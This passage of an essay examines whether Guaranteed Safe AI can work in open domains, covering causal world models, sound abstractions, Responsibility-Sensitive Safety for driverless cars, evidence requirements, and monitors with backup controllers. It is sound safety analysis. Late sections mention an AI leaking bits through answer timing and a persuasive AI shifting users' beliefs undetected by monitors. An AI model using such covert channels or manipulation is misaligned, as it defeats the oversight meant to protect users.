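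A world model has to predict the effects of an AI system's actions, and records of the past may not contain that information, no matter how many there are. For example, *X* could be how closely nurses monitor a patient and *Y* how ill the patient is. Suppose each is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

One theory is that *X* causes *Y*:

*Y* = 0.8*X* + *E*,

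where *E* is random variation, independent of *X*, with a variance of 0.36. The other is that *Y* causes *X*:

*X* = 0.8*Y* + *E*,

where *E* is independent of *Y*. Under either theory, both quantities have a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and the correlation is 0.8. If everything follows a normal distribution, the two theories give exactly the same probability to any set of records.

The two theories make different predictions when someone sets *X* deliberately. Suppose a hospital's AI system orders a monitoring level of 2 for every patient. The first theory holds that close monitoring makes patients much sicker, so it predicts that *Y* will average 1.6. The second holds that nurses watch patients who are already ill and that doing so is harmless, so it predicts an average of 0. A verifier that used the first theory would forbid close monitoring as dangerous.

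More records would not help. If *D* is the data, Bayes' rule gives the odds between theories *A* and *B* as

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

The fraction in the first brackets is always 1 here, so the odds after a billion records are the same as before the first one.

An experiment can change them quickly. Suppose doctors choose one patient at random, set the monitoring level to 2 and find that the patient's illness is exactly average, *Y* = 0. This result is about 21 times as likely under the second theory as under the first, so this one patient provides more evidence about the direction of cause than a billion records did.

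Outside knowledge can also settle the question. Nurses know that sick patients get more attention, and language models have read this many times. Sometimes the records contain a clue, such as which change came first or an unusual shape in the random variation. AI can find and apply such knowledge faster than people can, which supports the labor view wherever somebody already knows the answer. Such knowledge does not help with a combination of drugs that nobody has tried.

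### Keeping several theories at once

If the evidence does not show which of two theories is right, a cautious system should keep both. Yoshua Bengio therefore proposes maintaining a probability distribution over theories, and Dalrymple and colleagues adopt his proposal because many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. In the hospital, a verifier that had both theories would treat the effect of monitoring as unknown until somebody ran the experiment.

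Calculating the distribution exactly is feasible only for the smallest problems. With only ten variables, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to draw arrows from causes to their direct effects, even if the arrows can't form loops. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways of approximating the distribution.

One uses a generative flow network, a neural network that builds a theory piece by piece, for instance by adding one arrow at a time to a causal diagram. Training aims to make the chance of building theory *T* proportional to P(*D* | *T*) P(*T*). The trained network should then produce each theory about as often as the evidence warrants.

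The other, sequential Monte Carlo, starts with a collection of candidate theories, which may be programs. As each observation arrives, the computer raises the weight of candidates that predicted it and lowers the weight of the rest. It then drops low-weight candidates and copies or varies high-weight ones. The two methods can work together if the neural network suggests candidates and is trained on those that survive.

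Both get closer to the right distribution with more computation, but at any point they may have missed a whole group of plausible theories. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that this makes a proof of eventual convergence weaker than a proof of a definite bound. A developer who stops after a month of computation can't be sure that the estimated probability of an accident is right.

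A worse problem arises if the true theory is not among the candidates at all. Suppose that one theory of the rainwater tank predicts that the level will rise on 20 percent of days, and another predicts 30 percent. They disagree only about how often it rains. In fact a neighbor's air conditioner also drips into the tank, and the level rises on 50 of the next 100 days. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds in favor of the 30 percent theory by

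(0.3/0.2)⁵⁰ × (0.7/0.8)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000.

The system becomes almost certain of a theory that is wrong, simply because the alternative is worse.

In this case a simple check would expose the error. The 30 percent theory predicts about 30 rises in 100 days, give or take 5, but there were 50. An engineer who noticed this could ask a language model for other explanations, and it might well suggest the air conditioner. But the check can reveal only causes that were active while somebody was recording, so it would probably miss a gutter that rarely spills into the tank.

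Developers could reserve some probability for "none of these theories", but that option makes no predictions, so they would still have to decide what the tank might do if all the theories were wrong.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI along these lines. Several of the program-writing systems already contain parts of the proposal. Pinductor uses a language model's background knowledge to suggest likely programs and scores them using probability. PoE-World weights many small programs but combines them into a single model instead of keeping rival models apart. WorldCoder estimates which program is most worth repairing, not which is most likely to be true. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reliable distribution over theories of an open domain.

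### Discoveries that rest on years of data

Weather forecasting is one of the best examples of AI learning how a complicated natural system behaves. Learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast match or beat the physics programs that forecasters have refined for decades, and they use far less computation per forecast. Scientists did not have to write down every atmospheric process to build these models, which is evidence that AI can do more than reorganize what people have already put into words.

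But these models needed decades of observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations. GraphCast learned from about 40 years of data, in which a physics program had filled the gaps between measurements. No comparable archive exists for a city or a hospital ward, and AI cannot go back and collect one.

Learned weather models are also black boxes, at Level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. They predict tomorrow's rain but don't provide laws that a verifier could use. Their task is easier than that of a world model for an AI system, because forecasters rarely change the weather they are forecasting. Using such a model to predict the effects of cloud seeding would raise the same problem as the hospital's records.

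A discovery in biology could also depend on evidence people had spent years collecting. For example, a research group might study an enzyme system for four years and share its findings with an AI, which then works out what the enzymes do.

If AI noticed something the researchers had missed, that would be a real contribution and would show that AI can speed up the interpretation of evidence. It would be much weaker evidence that AI could have replaced the four years of study or done that work faster.

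### AI that runs its own experiments

The natural reply is that AI can do the experiments too. It can also choose them well, which may matter more than doing them fast. Suppose a scientist has 1,000 possible explanations and each experiment can rule out half of those that remain. Ten experiments are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while testing the explanations one at a time could take 999. Choosing experiments this well is largely a matter of reasoning, so AI should improve at it. But ten experiments are enough only if the results are clear and the true explanation is among the 1,000.

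Robots can also carry out experiments. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Its software proposed recipes based on the scientific literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. When a recipe failed, the software revised it. Other chemists disputed the result, arguing that the A-Lab had misidentified many of its products and had not made any new materials.

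The dispute was about interpreting measurements, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but the pace of experiments is harder to change. The A-Lab attempted between three and four targets a day, while AlphaProof could check millions of attempted proofs in a few weeks. A second laboratory could double the number of compounds, but it would not shorten the hours a powder may need in a furnace.

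Even perfect experiments on slower processes take a long time. If each trial of a drug's long-term effects lasts five years, ten trials in a row take 50 years. Running all ten at once takes five years, but it requires many more patients, and researchers can't use the results of one trial to design the next. An early sign of the long-term effect would shorten the wait, but researchers need long trials to confirm that the sign is reliable. In such cases, Amdahl's law still severely limits how much AI can speed up the whole project. In electronics or chemistry, where many experiments take seconds or hours, AI could remove much more of the delay.

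Experiments on people and institutions also need permission. Researchers cannot start wars in randomly chosen countries to study the effects, and few cities would let an AI system cut off the power to see which patients at home depend on electricity. Simulations can suggest what might happen, but they include only the causes their designers put into them.

Experimenting also conflicts with the purpose of a safety guarantee. In GS AI, a world model must be in place before the verifier can approve an AI system's actions, but WorldCoder and the ARC-AGI-3 agents built their models by acting and sometimes failing. Medicine handles a similar conflict by starting with a few volunteers and low doses, then expanding the trial if nothing goes wrong. People could supervise an AI system's experiments in the same way, allowing small, reversible ones first. Each stage would have to last long enough for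 harm to appear, however quickly the AI could plan the next one.

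## Whether cautious bounds can stand in for missing knowledge

Proponents' main reply to the skeptics is that a world model can leave out any amount of detail as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee needs "accuracy, not exactness". For example, a claim that a temperature stays below 50 can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature at any given moment. If people could find such bounds for a hospital or a city, they would not have to learn in detail how it works, and slow experiments would matter much less.

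### What soundness requires

Dalrymple and colleagues give the exact condition in a footnote. Let *X* be the set of states of the real system and let *f* be its dynamics, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over next states. The model has a simpler set of states *A*, its own dynamics *g*, and a relation *a* that links each real state to the model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

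*f* ; *a* ⪯ *a* ; *g*.

The semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ means roughly "allows nothing beyond". On the left, the real system takes a step and someone describes the result in the model's terms. On the right, someone describes the starting state and then the model takes a step. The condition holds if every result on the left is also possible on the right. Refinement proofs check much the same condition between two formal models, but here one side is the real world, or the physical laws that represent it.

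Suppose a model of the rainwater tank records the water level only in bands of 10 cm. Each second, the model allows the water to stay in its band or move up one. With the original inflow of at most 0.02 cubic meters a second, the real level rises at most 1 cm a second, so it never skips a band and the model is sound. The model is still sound in the storm, when the level rises 6 cm a second. It fails only if the inflow exceeds 0.2 cubic meters a second, because the water could then rise more than 10 cm in one step and skip a band.

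This crude model therefore holds in the storm, where the more precise one failed. But it also allows for the water rising ten bands, or 1 m, in the 10 seconds the valve takes to close. To rule out an overflow, the controller has to give the closing command before the water reaches 2 m, although a command at 2.4 m would have been early enough even in the storm. The owner loses the use of a third of the tank but needs to know less about the weather.

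Somebody still has to know something about *f*, because the condition compares the model with *f*. For the tank, it is enough to know that the inflow never exceeds 0.2 cubic meters a second. An engineer might get this from the width of the pipe, which limits the flow in any weather. The best point in the proponents' favor is that a bound like this takes far less knowledge than a forecast. It helps less in a hospital, where few of the important quantities have a comparable physical limit.

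Where nobody can assign a probability, Ammann would use imprecise probability, which works with a set of distributions, *C*, as davidad's infra-Bayesian models do. The verifier then uses the worst one:

upper bound on harm = the largest value of *p*(harm) for any *p* in *C*.

Suppose that on any day there is at most a 1 percent chance of a dangerous storm and at most a 1 percent chance that the valve is stuck open. If the two are independent, the chance of both is at most 1 in 10,000. If nobody knows whether they are independent, *C* has to include the possibility that storms jam the valve open, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. This bound correctly accounts for what is unknown, but the guarantee is 100 times weaker.

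### A pedestrian at the curb

In city traffic, the same caution can leave nothing useful to do. Take a car traveling at 15 m/s, or about 34 miles an hour. It needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It stops after 0.5 + 15/6 = 3 seconds, having covered

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26 m.

A car is moving at 14 m/s, and a pedestrian is standing 20 m ahead of it and 2 m from its lane. If she starts to run toward the lane at 3 m/s, she enters it after 0.67 seconds. The car is then about 10 m away and has not slowed, so it cannot stop in time.

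People can run at 3 m/s, so a sound model of pedestrians has to allow this. The verifier will then reject any plan to drive past her at 15 m/s. If we ignore steering, the car can always stop before a pedestrian *d* meters from the lane reaches it when

0.5 + *v*/6 ≤ *d*/3, or *v* ≤ 2*d* − 3.

For *d* = 2, the limit is 1 m/s, which is slower than walking. To travel at 15 m/s, the car would need 9 m of empty ground on each side of its lane, which few city streets have. A better-engineered car that reacted instantly and braked at 8 m/s² could pass her at 5.3 m/s, still only about 12 miles an hour.

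The alternative is to leave the sudden dash out of the model. The verifier then approves normal driving, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that people standing at the curb do not run in front of cars. This assumption is almost always true, but it fails when a child chases a ball into the road.

A modeler could compromise by assigning a small probability to a pedestrian dashing in front of the car, but someone would then have to measure that probability. Suppose the model puts it below one in a billion for each pedestrian the car passes. By the usual 3/*n* bound, observers would have to watch three billion pedestrians without seeing a dash to be 95 percent confident in that figure. If a car passes 100 pedestrians a mile, that takes 30 million miles. A large company could collect this much evidence, but a proof or caution could not replace it.

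A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues makes the same objection about software. The model has to distinguish code that exploits an undiscovered vulnerability from ordinary code. A cautious model that can't tell them apart would never let any code run, so the commenter concludes that being conservative "doesn't seem to buy much". Hatfield-Dodds goes further in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calling it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can avoid being vacuous. His objection is wrong as a general claim, because the security proofs for the HACMS quadcopter allowed for any program at all on its Linux side and were still useful. This worked because the seL4 kernel confined that program, and nothing comparable confines the pedestrian unless the city builds a fence.

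### Choosing what to assume about other people

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, make this choice openly in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They describe a car surrounded by other cars on a highway, where it can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. A car that avoided every such situation would have to stay in the parking lot. They also accept that driving becomes impossible if a driver must allow for the worst that other road users could do.

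The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model changes the specification so that the car must avoid only the accidents it would cause, rather than every accident, and may make "reasonable" assumptions about everyone else. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

The rule for following another car shows how this works. Let *v* be the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. RSS assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than *B*. The minimum safe gap is

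*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up how far the car behind travels before it stops, and the last is how far the car in front travels. The proof is by induction. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car behind brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, so it never hits the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then about 15 m. If *B* were infinite, the driver behind would have to treat the car in front as if it were stopped, and the gap would grow to 29 m. With cars 4.5 m long, the lane would carry a little over half as much traffic.

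If the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. The driver behind can't know how hard the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that parameters like *B* "control the soundness/usefulness tradeoff" and want regulators to help set them. They aim to cover pedestrians and blocked views with the same method. For the pedestrian at the curb, this would mean deciding how suddenly a reasonable person steps out. The car might then hit someone who stepped out more suddenly and still meet its specification.

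Proof assistants can check the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves in KeYmaera X that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel, and derives monitors that test whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes. But *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the boundary between acceptable and reckless driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. An AI could quickly calculate the safe gap for any *B*, but to choose *B* it would need to know how people in a given city drive and how much risk they tolerate.

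### What driverless cars rely on

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, bases its public case for safety on crash records. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites these records as validation of its approach and calls the use of several types of sensor indispensable. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 percent less frequent.

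Waymo made the comparison itself. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out highways and that the cars operate where it almost never snows. But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, independently reached a similar result of 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles.

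Skeptics can point out that the most convincing safety record in an open domain comes from observation, without a published proof about what pedestrians can do. Proponents can answer that a low average rate of harm isn't a guarantee, and that other AI systems may be able to cause harm so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

### Cautious rules for biology and persuasion

Ammann applies the idea of a cautious bound to biology. Dickson had argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body. Ammann replies that a guarantee could use a much simpler rule that flags any genetic sequence that might help something enter human cells. This answers Dickson's point about simulation well, because the rule would not require predicting how ill a particular person would become.

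However, the rule covers only one route to harm. A crop disease, for example, could cause a famine without entering a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that the rule would also exclude some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. She suggests building a store of antibodies against whatever the rule flags and refusing only the sequences that no antibody could neutralize, though she says this is too hard for today's technology.

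The rule also depends on reliable predictions of which molecules bind to human cells. A predictor that misses one dangerous sequence in 1,000 may be good enough to prevent accidents. But someone who could submit 1,000 dangerous sequences, each with an independent chance of being missed, would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Setting the predictor to flag more sequences would catch more of the dangerous ones but also block more medicine. The bound therefore reduces how much screeners need to know, but they still need laboratory measurements of how often the predictor is wrong.

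A similar proposal covers manipulation. One commenter on Ammann's post interprets her limits on what an AI may communicate as a bound on human psychology: no message shorter than *N* bits can do a person serious harm. A verifier could enforce this limit without a theory of persuasion. But the commenter adds that nobody knows a good value for *N*. It would also depend on time, because 1,000 bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. An AI could also leak extra bits through how long it takes to answer. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, which is enough for a convincing lie about a medical emergency. A small enough *N* would be safe but would rule out most of what people want from an AI.

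### The price of evidence

When no design or law of physics supplies a bound, observation has to. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for a model with an error rate of at most ε per step shows how much observation a strong guarantee would take. A policy with a proof of safety stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 1 − *n*ε.

Suppose that a step lasts one second and that people will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

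ε ≈ 10⁻⁴ / (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

The model can therefore be wrong in only one second out of about 315 billion. Statisticians call the 3/*n* bound the rule of three. Under this rule, observers need 3/ε seconds without an error to be 95 percent confident that the model meets this limit. That is about 30,000 years of operation by one system, and shorter or longer steps would not change the figure. A single error would raise it to about 47,000 years.

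The formula is pessimistic, because most errors in a model don't hurt anyone. If only one error in 1,000 led to an accident, 30 years of error-free operation would be enough. But relying on that fraction would also require evidence for it.

Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about life-critical software in 1993. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving.

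That distance looked impractical at the time. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles each quarter, so it could cover 275 million in less than a year and a half, and its total is already close to that. But those miles include at least one death. According to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Under RSS, the Waymo car would probably not be at fault, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

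Road testing is still far from being able to confirm a stricter target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than people manage. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Driving that far without a death would not be enough to confirm the target, because a car that kills someone once in 30 billion miles on average has a 37 percent chance of doing so. The rule of three requires 90 billion miles without a death, which would take 450 years at Waymo's current pace.

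### What makes evidence cheaper

A large fleet collects evidence quickly. A million copies of a household robot would accumulate 30,000 years of operation in 11 days. This works for local causes, such as a loose rug or a curious dog, because each home is a fairly separate test, but not for causes that affect every home at once. Eleven days in July would provide no evidence about winter power cuts, however many robots took part. Evidence about a country's electricity grid or economy can't be collected this way either, because the country has only one of each.

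Knowing a system's structure helps more. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant parts each fail with probability at most 1/*n*, and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability at most 1/*n*². To keep the probability of joint failure to 1 in 10,000 a year, each part can have at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 years of testing without a failure for each part, or 600 in total, compared with 30,000 for testing the system as a whole.

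Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this approach for sensing. They estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate their sensors, compared with a billion hours for the whole car. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog thick enough to make both fail came once in 1,000 years, that alone would make the chance of failure 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the target of 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for software, where separately written programs may share mistakes and testing cannot easily show that they don't.

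AI could help a great deal here by searching designs for common causes of failure and by proving which parts of a system a change leaves untouched. The proofs matter because developers keep changing their software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after one changed line of planning code, the count of miles has to start again at zero. This is too strict if a proof shows that the new line cannot affect braking. The old evidence about braking would then still be valid, even where a proof could not replace it.

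### What makes evidence worthless

Even a huge record is of limited use once conditions change. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the pause was not simply a response to crashes there. Waymo's city miles could not show whether its cars were safe around freeway construction, and they would not show whether the cars were safe during a first winter in a snowy city either.

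Sometimes the AI system causes the change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts one driving policy's accident rate. Developers then write a new policy that, once in 100 million times, confuses human drivers by doing something odd. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because nobody has confused them that way before. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

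The calculation also fails against adversaries, because the probability ε describes how often the model is wrong when nobody is trying to make it wrong. Even 30,000 years without an incident are no evidence about an attacker who can exploit the model's omissions at will. A guarantee against an attacker needs a bound that holds in every case, such as the isolation seL4 provides, and these are the hardest bounds to find in open domains.

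### Short horizons and backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI system for only a short time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Cautious models can rule out more over short horizons. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere in an area of about 28 square meters after one second, but about 2,800 square meters after ten. A verifier that rechecks her position every second therefore has a much smaller area to allow for.

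Shorter horizons don't reduce the amount of evidence needed. A year contains more than three million ten-second periods, and if the model has the same chance of error in each second, dividing the year into these periods doesn't change the total risk. Short horizons also don't help when an action commits the system for longer than the horizon. A car moving at 15 m/s needs three seconds to stop, so a proof that covers only the next second is not enough on its own.

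Ammann describes a design that fills this gap, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, conservative backup. The verifier checks only that the system will still be in a recoverable state after the next couple of steps, one from which the backup can keep it safe. If the check fails, the backup takes over, so the verifier does not have to prove that everything the advanced controller might ever do is safe.

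In the rainwater tank example, the advanced controller could be an AI that tries to store as much water as possible, and the backup could simply close the valve. With an inflow of at most 0.02 cubic meters a second, the level rises by at most 0.1 m while the valve closes, so every level up to 2.9 m is recoverable. The level can rise by 0.02 m in two seconds, so the AI can take any action until the water reaches 2.88 m, and nobody needs to understand its strategy.

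This greatly reduces the work of proving safety, because the proof covers a simple valve instead of a complicated AI. But the 2.9 m limit still comes from the world model. At the storm's inflow of 0.12 cubic meters a second, only levels up to 2.4 m are recoverable, and a backup triggered at 2.88 m would act far too late. For a car, the usual backup is to brake, and a state is recoverable if the car can stop before reaching anything that might enter its path. With the pedestrian at the curb, the car must again either pass her at 1 m/s or assume that she will stay where she is.

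The best backups depend on very little of the model. An overflow pipe just below the rim of the tank would carry away extra water whether it came from the roof, the garage or the neighbor's gutter. Its designer would not need to know the source, only to make the pipe wide enough for the total. Some open domains have an equivalent, such as a circuit breaker that cuts the current whatever caused the surge. It is harder to think of one for a rumor or an epidemic.

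### Whether a guarantee needs a monitor

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Another commenter adds that if GS AI is only one imperfect layer of protection among several, the word "guaranteed" is a misnomer.

A monitor is useful even when a system has a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether its conditions still hold. Elevator makers likewise fit an emergency brake even after calculating that the cable will bear the load. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that installing a monitor means accepting that the model might be wrong, so the safety of the whole system depends partly on how good the monitor is.

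Suppose that a monitor and its backup deal with 99 percent of the model's errors in time. The model could then be wrong 100 times as often, and engineers would need 300 years of observation instead of 30,000. They would also have to confirm the 99 percent figure, which by the rule of three means showing that the monitor and backup can handle about 300 errors in a row. Engineers can create errors deliberately, by jamming valves or feeding false readings to sensors, so this test might take weeks instead of centuries. But the result would depend on which errors they chose, and they can't include ones that nobody has thought of.

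A monitor can catch some of those anyway, because it can detect a discrepancy without identifying the cause. If the garage pipe keeps filling the tank after the valve has closed, the monitor detects that the level is rising when the model predicts it will stay constant. Closing the valve can't help at that point, but an alarm could alert someone to open a drain in the 70 seconds before the water reaches the rim.

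False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it checks the model every second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will interrupt the system about 31 times a year. That hardly matters for a tank, but a car that braked hard for no reason 31 times a year would annoy its passengers and might cause crashes. Engineers can require stronger evidence before the backup takes over, but the backup will then react later to real errors.

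The other limit is time, because the monitor has to detect the error and the backup has to finish its work before the harm occurs. Ammann's table-tennis robot would meet this condition easily, since the worst result of a bad prediction is a lost point. The car would fail it, because it takes three seconds to stop and the pedestrian needs only 0.67 seconds to reach the lane. Some actions, such as releasing an organism or publishing a password, leave no time for a backup because they can't be undone, so the model has to be right before the system acts.

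Other harms never appear in the monitor's readings. A persuasive AI could slowly change what its users believe while every measured quantity stayed within its normal range. A hospital could compare each patient's pulse and blood pressure with the model every minute and still miss that a drug damages the liver after five years. Switching to the backup when the first cases appeared would protect new patients, but not those who had taken the drug from the start.
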